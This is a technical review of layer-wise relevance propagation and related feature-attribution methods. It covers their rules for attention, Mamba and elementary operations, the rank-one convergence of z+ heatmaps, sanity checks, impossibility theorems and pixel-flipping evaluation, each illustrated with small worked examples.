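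You et al. also prove that the result of the equal split depends on how a product is bracketed. Take $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 4 = 24$. Computed as $(2 \cdot 3) \cdot 4$, the factors receive 6, 6 and 12. Computed as $2 \cdot (3 \cdot 4)$, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Treating all three as one product gives 8 each, which is also the Shapley answer when the reference is zero. A chain of two-way splits can therefore disagree with Shapley even though each split agrees with it. Some attention layers omit the softmax and so can multiply queries, keys and values in either order. You et al. trained small networks with such layers on handwritten digits and found that the two orders gave different explanations.

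### What Deep Taylor Decomposition contributes

Ali and colleagues design their rules to conserve relevance, without using Deep Taylor Decomposition. They call the rules "ad-hoc", though they mention that the rule for attention has a theoretical justification for LSTMs.

That justification applies only partly to attention. It holds for a single product $A_{ji}V_{ip}$, because a softmax weight, like a sigmoid gate, is never exactly zero. But an attention output is a sum of products, which has other roots. In the example with values 2 and −2, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give an output of zero without any change to the values. An expansion at that root is exact and assigns a relevance of 0.5 to each weight and none to the values, the opposite of the LSTM rule.

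*AttnLRP* presents all its new rules as results of Deep Taylor Decomposition, but the framework's role differs from rule to rule:

- **Softmax: inspired.** The expansion is at the input itself, which isn't a root. Each first-order term contains the difference between the input and the reference point, so here all the terms are zero. *AttnLRP* gets a nonzero answer by regrouping the expansion and taking derivative times input as the relevance. As the paper notes, this is gradient × input for that layer.
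- **Products: inspired.** The expansion is again at the input. As at an LSTM gate, derivative times input counts the product twice, and halving it gives the rule. Shapley values with a zero reference are a better justification, because they give the equal split without a correction.
- **Normalization: derived in part.** The reference point is zero, which is a true root. The derivatives there show that each output depends only on its own input, so the expansion supports the direction in which relevance flows. But with $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and a variance of 1, the first-order term is about a thousand times the actual output. The rule gets the right amount only by assigning the huge remainder to the same input.

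For attention, then, the theory again leaves the choice between the rules to experiment.

### State-space models

A state-space model reads a sequence one step at a time, like an LSTM, and keeps a hidden state $h_t$:

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t .$$

In older state-space models, the matrices $\bar A$, $\bar B$ and $C$ are the same at every step. *Mamba* (2023) computes them from the input, so what the model keeps can depend on the input, and the amount of computation grows only linearly with sequence length. The three matrices act like the forget, input and output gates. Each block then multiplies the result by one more gate, $y = z_A \cdot z_B$, where $z_A$ comes from the state-space layer and $z_B$ is another function of the input.

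In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) use both treatments of gates. They hold the three matrices constant, as LRP-all does with LSTM gates, but divide the relevance of the final product equally between $z_A$ and $z_B$. They derive their method by finding the layers where gradient × input breaks conservation and repairing each one, without using Deep Taylor Decomposition.

The measure is again the area between removal curves. On the image classifier Vim-S, *MambaLRP* scored 4.72, compared with 2.68 for the best attention-based method and −0.02 for gradient × input. On film reviews with Mamba-2.8B, it scored 1.16, compared with 0.82 for a simpler version of LRP that repairs only the normalization layers.

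Holding the matrices constant was the most important repair. Without it, the scores fell from 1.98 to 0.58 on film reviews (with a smaller Mamba model) and from 4.72 to 0.14 on images. Yet a constant gate was the worst choice for the final product:

| Treatment of the final gate | Film reviews | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1.98 | 4.72 |
| Plain gradient, which doubles the relevance | 1.72 | 4.02 |
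| Constant gate | 1.58 | 3.59 |

Treating the gate as constant conserves relevance but did worse than letting the relevance double. Calling $z_B$ a gate may be misleading, because unlike an LSTM gate, which stays between 0 and 1, it has no upper limit and can carry as much content as $z_A$.

Holding the matrices constant has a drawback that these scores don't measure. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe their rule as treating the selective model as a non-selective one, so the explanation leaves out the selection mechanism that distinguishes Mamba from its predecessors. A word receives no relevance for causing the model to keep or discard a later word.

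### Rules for elementary operations

Every new architecture so far has needed its own LRP rules. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) try to avoid this with DynamicLRP, which assigns a rule to each of 47 elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Deep-learning software already records these operations in a computation graph to calculate gradients. The graph doesn't store every value LRP needs, so DynamicLRP postpones a step until it can recover the missing values from further back in the graph.

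The rules covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 models, including Mamba. For Mamba, Lee and Millan Arias checked only this coverage, not the accuracy of the explanations. In their question-answering test, the most relevant token was inside the correct answer in 93.7% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP and *AttnLRP* both scored 1.46, but DynamicLRP skipped the softmax in that experiment, so the result does not support the softmax rule.

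DynamicLRP relies on Deep Taylor Decomposition only through the older rules it adopts. Giving an operation a rule is easier than justifying that rule. To illustrate the approach, Lee and Millan Arias divide the relevance of a sum in proportion to the absolute sizes of its terms. Bach and colleagues used the same division in 2015 as a counterexample to show that conservation isn't enough. Working with single operations also makes the bracketing problem harder to avoid, since two programs for the same function may record different products.

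### Uses in 2026

Several papers from 2026 apply these rules. *CRANE* (2026) sums relevance at individual neurons to find those that a multilingual model uses for a particular language. It uses *AttnLRP*'s extensions and states conservation as its principle, although the softmax rule loses some relevance. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) combines rules for softmax, attention products and normalization to trace an answer back to its multimodal input, aiming to reduce hallucinations.

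*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a modified gradient × input, based on *AttnLRP*, to models that forecast time series. It averages the absolute relevance of each variable and uses the result as a stand-in for the average squared derivative. The two can differ because relevance also depends on the size of the input. Unless the variables share a scale, one with large values can rank highly even if the forecast is barely sensitive to it.

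## Do the explanations depend on the whole network and on the class explained?

An image classifier computes a separate score for every class, and LRP can explain any of them. If a picture shows a cat and a dog, the heatmap for "cat" should differ from the heatmap for "dog". A heatmap should also change if someone replaces the weights of the last few layers with random numbers, because the network then computes something else. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this second check in 2018. Guided backpropagation, which propagates the gradient backwards but sets negative values to zero on the way, was among the methods that failed it.

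Sixt and colleagues ran both checks on a longer list of methods in 2020, and most methods with modified backward rules failed, including the $z^+$-rule, the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, and PatternAttribution. On VGG-16, for example, the $z^+$ heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" looked the same. With both heatmaps scaled between 0 and 1, the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of their difference was only 0.00037.

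### A product of non-negative matrices

The cause is easiest to see if we write each backward step as a matrix. Let $R^{(l)}$ be the list of relevances in layer $l$, with layer 0 as the input and layer $L$ as the output. Then

$$R^{(0)} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_L\, R^{(L)} .$$

Each column of a matrix $Z_l$ contains the fractions of one upper neuron's relevance that each lower neuron receives. Under the $z^+$-rule, no fraction is negative and every column sums to 1.

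Suppose that every layer has two neurons and the same matrix:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.4 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An explanation of class A starts with a relevance of 1 on the first output neuron, and an explanation of class B with a relevance of 1 on the second. The two explanations develop as follows:

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.600, 0.400 | 0.300, 0.700 |
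| 2 | 0.480, 0.520 | 0.390, 0.610 |
| 4 | 0.433, 0.567 | 0.425, 0.575 |
| 8 | 0.429, 0.571 | 0.429, 0.571 |

Each layer multiplies the difference between the explanations by 0.3. After eight layers, the columns of the product agree to three decimal places. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one vector $c$ has rank one, and it turns any relevance vector into a multiple of $c$, which here is $c$ times the total relevance. If class A had a score of 10 and class B a score of 2, the heatmap for A would have the same pattern as the heatmap for B but be five times as strong. Software usually rescales heatmaps before displaying them, which removes this difference too.

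The vector $c$ still depends on the picture and on the lower layers, because the matrices are computed from those layers' weights and activations. Different pictures therefore get different heatmaps, so a user who looks at only one class per picture may never notice the problem.

Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices converges to rank one if the matrices approach a limit with no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. In their proof, multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces the columns with mixtures of the old ones, so the new columns lie inside the cone that the old ones span. The widest angle between columns therefore can't grow, and under these conditions it shrinks to zero.

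A real network has a finite number of layers, so the theorem doesn't establish how close it gets to convergence. Sixt and colleagues simulated the convergence with random matrices the same sizes as VGG-16's layers. The product of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications its columns were identical up to rounding error. Setting half the entries to zero slowed convergence only slightly.

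Convolutional layers are a partial exception. Neurons at distant positions in the image share no inputs, so their columns are orthogonal. Convergence happens locally first, then spreads across the image as the fields of view of successive layers overlap.

Negative entries can prevent convergence. In a small network with $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ at the input (1, 2), $h_1$ passes a third of its relevance to $x_1$ under both LRP-0 and the $z^+$-rule. But $h_2$ passes nothing to $x_1$ under the $z^+$-rule and −1 times its relevance under LRP-0. The gap between the two neurons' explanations therefore shrinks to 1/3 under the $z^+$-rule and grows to 4/3 under LRP-0. If this growth continued through many layers, the explanations would stay distinct, but they would also contain many large relevances of opposite sign, like the noisy heatmaps that the $z^+$-rule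 was meant to avoid.

### Three networks and three measures

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with 200 validation images for each dataset. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, to measure how similar two heatmaps looked.

In the first test, Sixt and colleagues compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that converge, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In the second test, they randomized the weights layer by layer, starting at the output. The methods that converge gave similar heatmaps even after the randomization reached the convolutional layers. Randomizing the last layer sometimes made a positive score negative, which reversed the sign of the whole $z^+$ heatmap. They therefore also computed the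 similarity with the heatmap inverted and kept the higher value.

The third test replaced the relevances at some layer with two different sets of random numbers, passed both sets back, and measured the angle between the results. All methods except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means the same direction), though the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$ converged less strongly on VGG-16. Even on the six-layer network, the median for the $z^+$-rule was above 0.999999, so the problem isn't confined to very deep networks. In convolutional layers, however, this test compares directions separately at each position, so it misses changes in how much relevance each position gets, which the first two tests detect.

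DeepLIFT passed because, although it tracks positive and negative relevance separately, it lets negative weights turn one into the other at each linear layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, two separate chains of matrices remained, and both converged. This is good evidence for their explanation, because they correctly predicted from the theory the effect of changing a single component.

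The evidence is weaker for PatternAttribution. Its matrices can contain negative entries, so the theorem doesn't apply, and Sixt and colleagues based their account on measurements of one set of learned patterns.

### The right object for the wrong answer

A benchmark called CLEVR-XAI seemed to contradict these results. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used pictures of three to ten simple objects on a grey surface, each paired with questions such as what shape an object has. A program generated the pictures and questions, so they knew which objects mattered for each answer. There were 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object, and 100,000 complex ones. A good explanation should put most of its relevance on the objects the question is about.

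LRP was among the best of eleven methods in the published version, according to *benchmarking neural network explanations*, an announcement from BIFOLD, Samek's institute. The successful rule was $z^+$, which had failed the other checks. According to Sixt and Landgraf, the published paper suggested that the convergence problem might matter mainly for networks with very many layers.

Sixt and Landgraf retrained the same type of model, a relation network, and reached 93.47% accuracy, close to the original 93.3%. For 1000 cases, they compared the $z^+$ heatmap for the correct answer with the heatmap for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", and with the heatmap for the correct answer with a different question as input.

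Changing the question moved the relevance to other objects, while changing the answer made no visible difference. Most pixels changed little in either comparison, but the number that changed by nearly the full range was about ten times as large when the question changed as when the answer did.

The architecture accounts for this. The relation network divides the picture into a grid of 8 × 8 positions and forms all 64 × 64 pairs of them. It attaches the question embedding, a list of numbers computed by an LSTM, to every pair, and further layers process the result. A different question therefore changes the activations in those layers, which changes the fractions by which the $z^+$-rule divides relevance. Sixt and Landgraf suggest that the embedding matches the image features best at the positions the question is about, so those positions get more relevance. The answer affects the explanation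 only through the choice of output neuron, and the later matrices largely erase the effect of that choice before the relevance reaches the picture.

The suggestion about matching features is plausible but untested. The main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because the picture stayed the same and the question enters the network only through its embedding.

Both groups were therefore right about what they measured. The heatmap shows which parts of the image the model used to answer the question, but not why it answered "cube" instead of "sphere". The benchmark couldn't detect this limitation because both answers concern the same object. Sixt and Landgraf also warn that retraining only the last layers for a new task would leave the $z^+$ explanation unchanged. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because it changed which output neuron was explained and not the weights.

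Arras and colleagues had offered another defence. They argue that nearly all layers of an ordinary classifier process the picture in the same way whatever the class, and only the last layer combines the features into separate scores, so similar heatmaps are unsurprising. I find this only partly convincing. It explains why the heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" might draw on the same features, but the last layer gives those features different weights for each class, and a faithful explanation should reflect that.

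### Mixing rules to restore class sensitivity

Developers of LRP had also noticed that some rules gave the same heatmap for every class, so they mixed rules. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) tested the usual composite, which uses LRP-0 or the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the layers below them. Some versions also spread relevance evenly over each neuron's inputs in the lowest layer.

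In a picture of a cat and a dog, each rule on its own highlighted the same areas for both animals, while the composites moved the relevance to the animal in question. To measure the effect, Kohlbrenner and colleagues divided the share of positive relevance inside an object's bounding box by the share of the picture that the box covers. Even relevance over the whole picture scores 1, and higher is better:

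| Rule | Pascal VOC, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, $\alpha = 1$ | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| Composite, $\alpha = 2$ | 2.48 | 1.80 |
| $\alpha = 1$ in every layer ($z^+$) | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| $\alpha = 2$ in every layer | 1.84 | 1.70 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.94 | 1.64 |

The composite helps most on Pascal VOC, where a picture can contain objects of several classes and the test covers each class in turn. On ImageNet, each picture has one labelled object, so a method can score well by highlighting that object whichever class is being explained. A test with one object per picture is therefore nearly useless for checking class sensitivity. Without the correction for box size, guided backpropagation scores 0.710 on ImageNet and the best composite scores 0.714.

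The measure also assumes that the classifiers rely on the objects rather than their surroundings. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or everything else, and covering the object lowered the score more.

Sixt and colleagues accept that the composite heatmaps on VGG-16 change with the class and the weights, but they object that only the coarse layout changes. Suppose the fully connected layers assign relevance to two regions, one showing a cat and the other a dog, and the convolutional layers divide each region's relevance between two pixels in fixed ratios, 7:3 for the cat and 4:6 for the dog. If the regions get 9 and 1 for the class "cat", the four pixels get 6.3, 2.7, 0.4 and 0.6. If the regions get 1 and 9 for "dog", the pixels get 0.7, 0.3, 3.6 and 5.4. The heatmap correctly moves from one animal to the other, but the ratios within each region stay the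 same. It can therefore show where the evidence for a class is, but not which details there count for one class and against another.

How well the remedy works also depends on the architecture. Sixt and colleagues found that the composite still converged globally on ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer. Its last convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, where a few 3 × 3 filters are enough to mix information from the whole image.

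Another proposed remedy, contrastive LRP, subtracts the heatmap for all other classes from the heatmap for the class of interest. Sixt and colleagues point out that this makes the remaining difference between the heatmaps visible but doesn't stop them from converging. If two normalized heatmaps had converged completely, subtracting one from the other would give zero everywhere.

### Are randomization tests fair?

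Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that randomization tests are a poor way to rank explanation methods. Several of these researchers helped develop LRP, but the arguments don't depend on who made them.

One problem is that noise gets a nearly perfect result although it explains nothing. SSIM depends on how two images vary together, and two heatmaps of independent random numbers don't vary together. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so the test favours methods based on them.

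A network with randomized upper layers still has a lot in common with the original. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the upper layers can't either, so a good explanation should give the grass no relevance before or after randomization. Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, also keep the randomized network similar to the original. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so we should expect little change in the explanations.

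Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose two groups of neurons of equal size feed into one neuron with random weights, and every activation in the first group is at least ten times any in the second. If the first group's total contribution is positive, their theorem implies that the second group's contribution exceeds it in at most about 3% of random draws of the weights.

Binder and colleagues were trying to explain why two kinds of test gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly under randomization but clearly beat gradient × input and integrated gradients when the researchers blurred the most relevant parts of 1000 ImageNet pictures. The conflict is less puzzling if a heatmap highlights the main object for every class, because blurring that object will lower the correct class's score whether or not the heatmap would differ for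 another class.

These criticisms show that some similarity after randomization is justified, and that a lower SSIM doesn't make one method better than another. Binder and colleagues still accept the randomization test as a check of whether randomization affects the explanation at all. Their arguments don't apply to the two-class test, in which the network and the picture stay the same. I think the two-class test is stronger evidence against the $z^+$-rule, and it is also easier to run.

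### A rival explanation from 2025

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) accept that the failure occurs but dispute the reason for it. In their account, rules that discard negative terms combine the weights of active neurons and so partly reconstruct the input image. They prove this for a network with one wide hidden layer of random weights. Random upper layers don't disturb the reconstruction, so the heatmap remains. The account also covers guided backpropagation, whose matrices can contain negative entries.

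To test it against the rank-one theory, they deleted most of the weights in the top layers of VGG-16 instead of randomizing them. In the fully connected layers, they kept the connections from only 0.25% of the input neurons. The heatmaps then lost much of their content, although under the rank-one theory, as Zheng and colleagues read it, no change to the top layers should matter. But deleting nearly all the weights can produce zero columns and orthogonal columns, which the theorem excludes, so the experiment doesn't refute it.

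In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues tested whether strong activations determine the heatmap by starting the backward pass from either the strongest 10% or the weakest 10% of active neurons in a layer. In the upper layers, the choice made no difference to the final heatmap. This is evidence against strong activations being the whole explanation. For the $z^+$-rule, the rank-one theory also predicts this result, since a nearly rank-one product gives the same pattern wherever the relevance starts.

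*Local Additive Feature Attribution* still lists failed sanity checks as a typical risk of modified backward rules and gives guided backpropagation as its example.

### Which rules does the finding cover?

The theorem covers rules whose fractions are never negative, namely the $z^+$-, $w^2$- and $z^{\mathcal B}$-rules. The original DTD papers recommended all three and treated the absence of negative relevance as a virtue, but it is also why these rules converge. In the measurements, the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ converges too. LRP-0 does not, and neither does the epsilon rule when $\varepsilon$ is small, because it is then almost the same as LRP-0.

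Sixt and colleagues didn't test the gamma rule, which lies between LRP-0 and $z^+$. In the small network above, the rule shrinks the gap between the two neurons' explanations when $\gamma$ is above 0.25 and widens it when $\gamma$ is lower. The threshold would differ in other networks, but a user who raises $\gamma$ to get a cleaner heatmap should check that the heatmap still changes with the class.

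Language models are less exposed to this problem than image classifiers. In their study of transformer language models, Arras and colleagues note that the epsilon rule is customary for text. LRP-all also uses this rule for LSTMs, with signed weights, so the theorem doesn't apply. The explanations could still become alike over a long sequence. Sixt and colleagues expect non-negative rules to converge in an unfolded recurrent network too, but they left measuring LSTMs and GRUs to future work. Comparing the explanations of two classes for the same sentence would take only one more backward pass.

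The kernel methods have too few layers for this kind of convergence. The outlier network divides its score only twice and has only one output to explain. In a two-class SVM, evidence for one class is evidence against the other, so explaining the other class should reverse the sign of every relevance. A randomization test, for example with random weights on the support vectors, would still be informative, but Sixt and colleagues, Binder and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues all tested image classifiers.

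## What do conservation and accuracy tests say about the quality of an explanation?

A heatmap can be wrong even if it changes with the class and the network's weights. An explanation may be called good because its scores add up to the output, because they reflect what the model uses, or because they help a person understand the model. Conservation guarantees only the first. Tests such as pixel-flipping are meant to measure the second, and only experiments with people can show the third.

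### Scores that add up

Conservation and positivity are not enough to make a heatmap a good explanation. The small network from the first section, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, outputs 5 at the input (1, 2). The two trivial heatmaps that Montavon and colleagues describe would give the features relevances of 2.5 and 2.5, or 5 and 0. Both are conservative and positive, but they depend only on the network's output, so they would be the same for any network that outputs 5 here, including one that ignores $x_1$.

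Positivity isn't necessary either, since a model can contain evidence against its own prediction. Conservation is necessary for reading relevance as an amount, for example to say that one word supplied a third of the score. Conservation doesn't matter for a ranking, because doubling every relevance leaves the order unchanged. In the Mamba experiments, a treatment of the final gate that doubled the relevance did better than one that conserved it.

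### Ignored features and equivalent networks

A stronger requirement is that a feature that doesn't affect the output should get zero relevance. Another is that two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same explanation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) calls this second requirement implementation invariance, and argues that how a network is built is irrelevant to assigning credit to its inputs.

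A variant of an earlier example tests both requirements. The network

$$f = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

has three hidden neurons, but the first two cancel, so it computes the same function as the single neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. At the input (1, 2) both networks output 2. With each rule applied in both layers, the relevances of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are:

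| Rule | Three-neuron network | One-neuron network |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 0.11, 0.89 | 0, 0.89 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.40, 1.60 | 0, 2 |
| $z^+$ | 0.67, 1.33 | 0, 2 |

Only LRP-0 passes. In a ReLU network it equals gradient × input, and the gradient depends only on the function the network computes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* attributes LRP's failure to its use of ratios in place of derivatives, because the chain rule does not hold for those ratios. LRP-0 therefore meets both requirements, but it is noisy, and the other rules were meant to improve on it.

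*Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that LRP treats equivalent networks alike if it uses standard rules and the networks have no biases. The table contradicts this, since the $z^+$-rule is standard and neither network has a bias.

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) arranged four photographs in a grid and gave each its own classification head, with no connection to the other three photographs. Any relevance outside the photograph being classified is therefore certainly wrong. LRP scored almost perfectly, but Rao and colleagues point out that someone could build an equivalent network in which relevance reaches the disconnected photographs. The three-neuron network is a small example of the same problem. A perfect score therefore applies to the network as built, not to every network that computes the same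 function.

The problem also arises in practice. Many image classifiers contain batch normalization layers, which a programmer can keep separate or merge into the neighbouring layers. The output is the same either way, but the relevances can differ. You and colleagues describe the usual remedy, canonization, which merges these layers before explaining anything. This gives everyone the same convention, but it wouldn't remove the two cancelling neurons above.

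The same-function requirement seems reasonable for heatmaps over the inputs, because they describe mechanisms poorly and most readers will take 0.67 to mean that $x_1$ affected the output. It is harder to defend for explanations of mechanism. The three-neuron network does compute with $x_1$ before cancelling it, which an engineer might want to know. Hao's two hand-built LSTMs gave identical answers by different means, so accounts of their mechanisms should differ.

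### Same decision, different values

Neuralizing a kernel machine can also change its explanation sharply, even when the explanation method stays the same. The network for the two-class SVM computes a function $g$ that has the same sign as the score $f$ but different values, so the same-function requirement doesn't apply. For the earlier machine with one support vector per class, gradient × input at (3, 1) gives $x_1$ a relevance of −0.81 for $f$ and 12 for $g$.

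This is acceptable if the user only wants to know why the machine predicted a class, because the decision depends only on the sign. Explaining $g$ also did better in Bley and colleagues' flipping tests.

The argument fails when the threshold changes. In the earlier example, a user who accepts only inputs with $f$ above 0.5 accepts (2, 2) and rejects (3, 1). No threshold on $g$ can separate them this way, because $g$ ranks the two inputs in the opposite order. The user would have to add the new threshold as a bias, as in the regression case. The outlier score $o = -\log g$ from the one-class machine is safer, because the logarithm preserves the ranking, so every threshold on one score has an equivalent on the other. But many other functions also preserve the ranking, so the size of the relevances depends on which one the researcher chose.

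### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether someone who sees only a feature's attribution can tell how the model behaves when that feature changes. For instance, would raising an applicant's income raise or lower the predicted chance of a loan? Their main theorem has four conditions:

- The attributions sum to $f(x)$ minus the average output over a set of reference inputs. This is completeness.
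- If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets what its own function would get alone. This is linearity.
- Some of the reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a piecewise linear function elsewhere.

Under these conditions, for any two ways the model might behave near the input, such as rising and falling, the worst-case probabilities of recognizing each one correctly add up to at most 1. Guessing by coin toss also gives a total of 1. For any local behaviour and any number, the proof constructs a model with that behaviour whose attribution is that number.

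LRP does not meet the conditions in general. It has no adjustable reference, so the origin is the natural choice. In a ReLU network without biases, $f(0) = 0$ and the conservative rules are complete relative to the origin. But this class of networks is not rich enough. For example, if a network with a single positive input outputs 2 at $x = 1$, its slope must be 2. Biases make the class richer, but then LRP-0 assigns part of the score to them, and the $z^+$-rule is meant to distribute all of $f(x)$ even if $f(0)$ isn't zero.

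The $z^+$-rule also violates linearity. The three-neuron network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ plus a function of $x_1$ that is always zero, so $x_1$ should receive no relevance, but the rule gives it 0.67. This example also contradicts *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, which lists LRP as linear without conditions.

The theorem therefore doesn't cover LRP as it stands, but the idea behind it does. Compare two networks with one input:

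$$f_A = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad f_B = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.75).$$

$f_A$ and $f_B$ both output 0 at the origin and 2 at $x = 1$, and the $z^+$-rule gives $x$ a relevance of 2 in both. Yet a small increase in $x$ raises $f_A$ and lowers $f_B$. LRP-0 gives the right signs, with relevances of 2 and −1, but in $f_B$ the remaining 3 goes to the bias, so the relevance of the input no longer equals the output. In this example, requiring the input's relevance to equal the output hides whether increasing $x$ raises or lowers the function.

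Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and compared the model's response with the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. The plain gradient and two other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as chance. They did not test LRP. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly.

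The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues implies that positive relevance in LRP doesn't mean that more of the feature would raise the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarizes the theorem too broadly when it says that no attribution method can have a small set of desirable properties together, because Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient reliably detects sensitivity to small enough changes.

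### What pixel-flipping measures

Pixel-flipping does query the model, so it seems to follow this advice. Its result depends on the infill, which is the value that replaces a removed feature. In the network with output 5 at (1, 2), an infill of 0 and an infill of 3 lead to opposite conclusions:

| Order of removal | Outputs with infill 0 | Outputs with infill 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 5, 1, 0 | 5, 8, 6 |
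| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 5, 6, 0 | 5, 5, 6 |

Starting with $x_2$ gives the lower, and therefore better, curve when the infill is 0, but starting with $x_1$ gives the lower curve when the infill is 3. All five LRP variants in the first section's table rank $x_2$ first, so they would pass the test with an infill of 0 and fail it with an infill of 3. An infill of 3 would be reasonable if 3 were the average value of both features.

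The effect also occurs beyond toy networks. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency mAP Comparison* reports that supposedly neutral infill images affect both occlusion heatmaps and the tests used to evaluate them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* finds little consistency in how researchers calculate saliency metrics and shows that the differences can significantly affect the results.

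Removing features also creates inputs unlike anything the model has seen. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data. The models $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ and $5x_1 - 4x_2$ then agree on every real input. Setting $x_1$ to zero at (1, 1) lowers the first model's output from 1 to 0.5 and the second's from 1 to −4. Both results are correct, but the models differ only on inputs that never occur. That difference may be exactly what matters to someone worried about tampering, but it's a distraction for someone who wants to know how the model handles ordinary data.

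One remedy, called remove and retrain, is to delete the top-ranked features from all the data, train a new model and measure how much accuracy falls. The new model is then tested on the same kind of altered inputs it was trained on, but each measurement requires a full training run. The test also measures the new model instead of the original. If the original relied on $x_1$ and the new one can switch to an identical $x_2$, accuracy won't fall, even though the explanation was right about the original.

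Explanation methods can also be tuned to the test, as with Bley and colleagues' kernel method and the 2026 study of gene-activity models. A family with many rules to choose from has more chances to do well by selection than a method with no such choice. The gains can be large. Rao and colleagues found that LRP's ability to locate the right photograph in a grid was highly sensitive to $\gamma$. Their measure counted only positive relevance, which they think helps explain the strong results of the $z^+$-rule.

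*Local Additive Feature Attribution* organizes attribution methods by five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference input, the path from the reference to the actual input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for conserving relevance. It argues that a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the model only if they share the other choices. The same applies to a disagreement between a method and a test. For example, LRP-0 compares the input with the origin, so a test that replaces removed features with the value 3 uses a different reference.

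The survey also proposes a checklist of ten things to report, including the exact output explained, the reference, and the result of a randomization test. The LRP rule has to be reported too, because the test result depends on it. One of the survey's tables lists LRP as passing the randomization test, but the evidence given is for the epsilon rule, and the $z^+$-rule fails.

### A weather model with known equations

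Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, avoid removal. They trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions that meteorologists often use as a test case. The network predicts the system's three variables 0.25 time units ahead from their current values, with an $R^2$ of 0.9999.

Because the equations are known, the derivative of the true forecast with respect to each variable can be calculated without the network. Higgs and colleagues turned these derivatives into three references. The plain derivative is the reference for the gradient. The derivative multiplied by the current state is the reference for gradient × input and LRP. The derivative accumulated along a path from a baseline is the reference for integrated gradients and Shapley values.

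Each group of methods agreed best with its own reference. The sizes of the attributions had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and only 0.19 to 0.33 with the others, except for LRP with the alpha-beta rule ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$). Gradient × input had a correlation of 0.95 with the epsilon and gamma versions of LRP but 0.68 with the alpha-beta version, although that version used the alpha-beta rule in just one layer and the epsilon rule in the rest.

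The reference for LRP is gradient × input with the true derivatives, so a rule that deliberately departs from the gradient, as the alpha-beta rule does, has to score lower. Its lower score therefore doesn't prove that it explains the network badly. The epsilon rule's good result mostly confirms that the network learned the right derivatives. The study does show that changing the rule in one layer changes the question being answered. Higgs and colleagues note that discarding negative contributions is a particular drawback in weather and climate, where opposing processes often balance.

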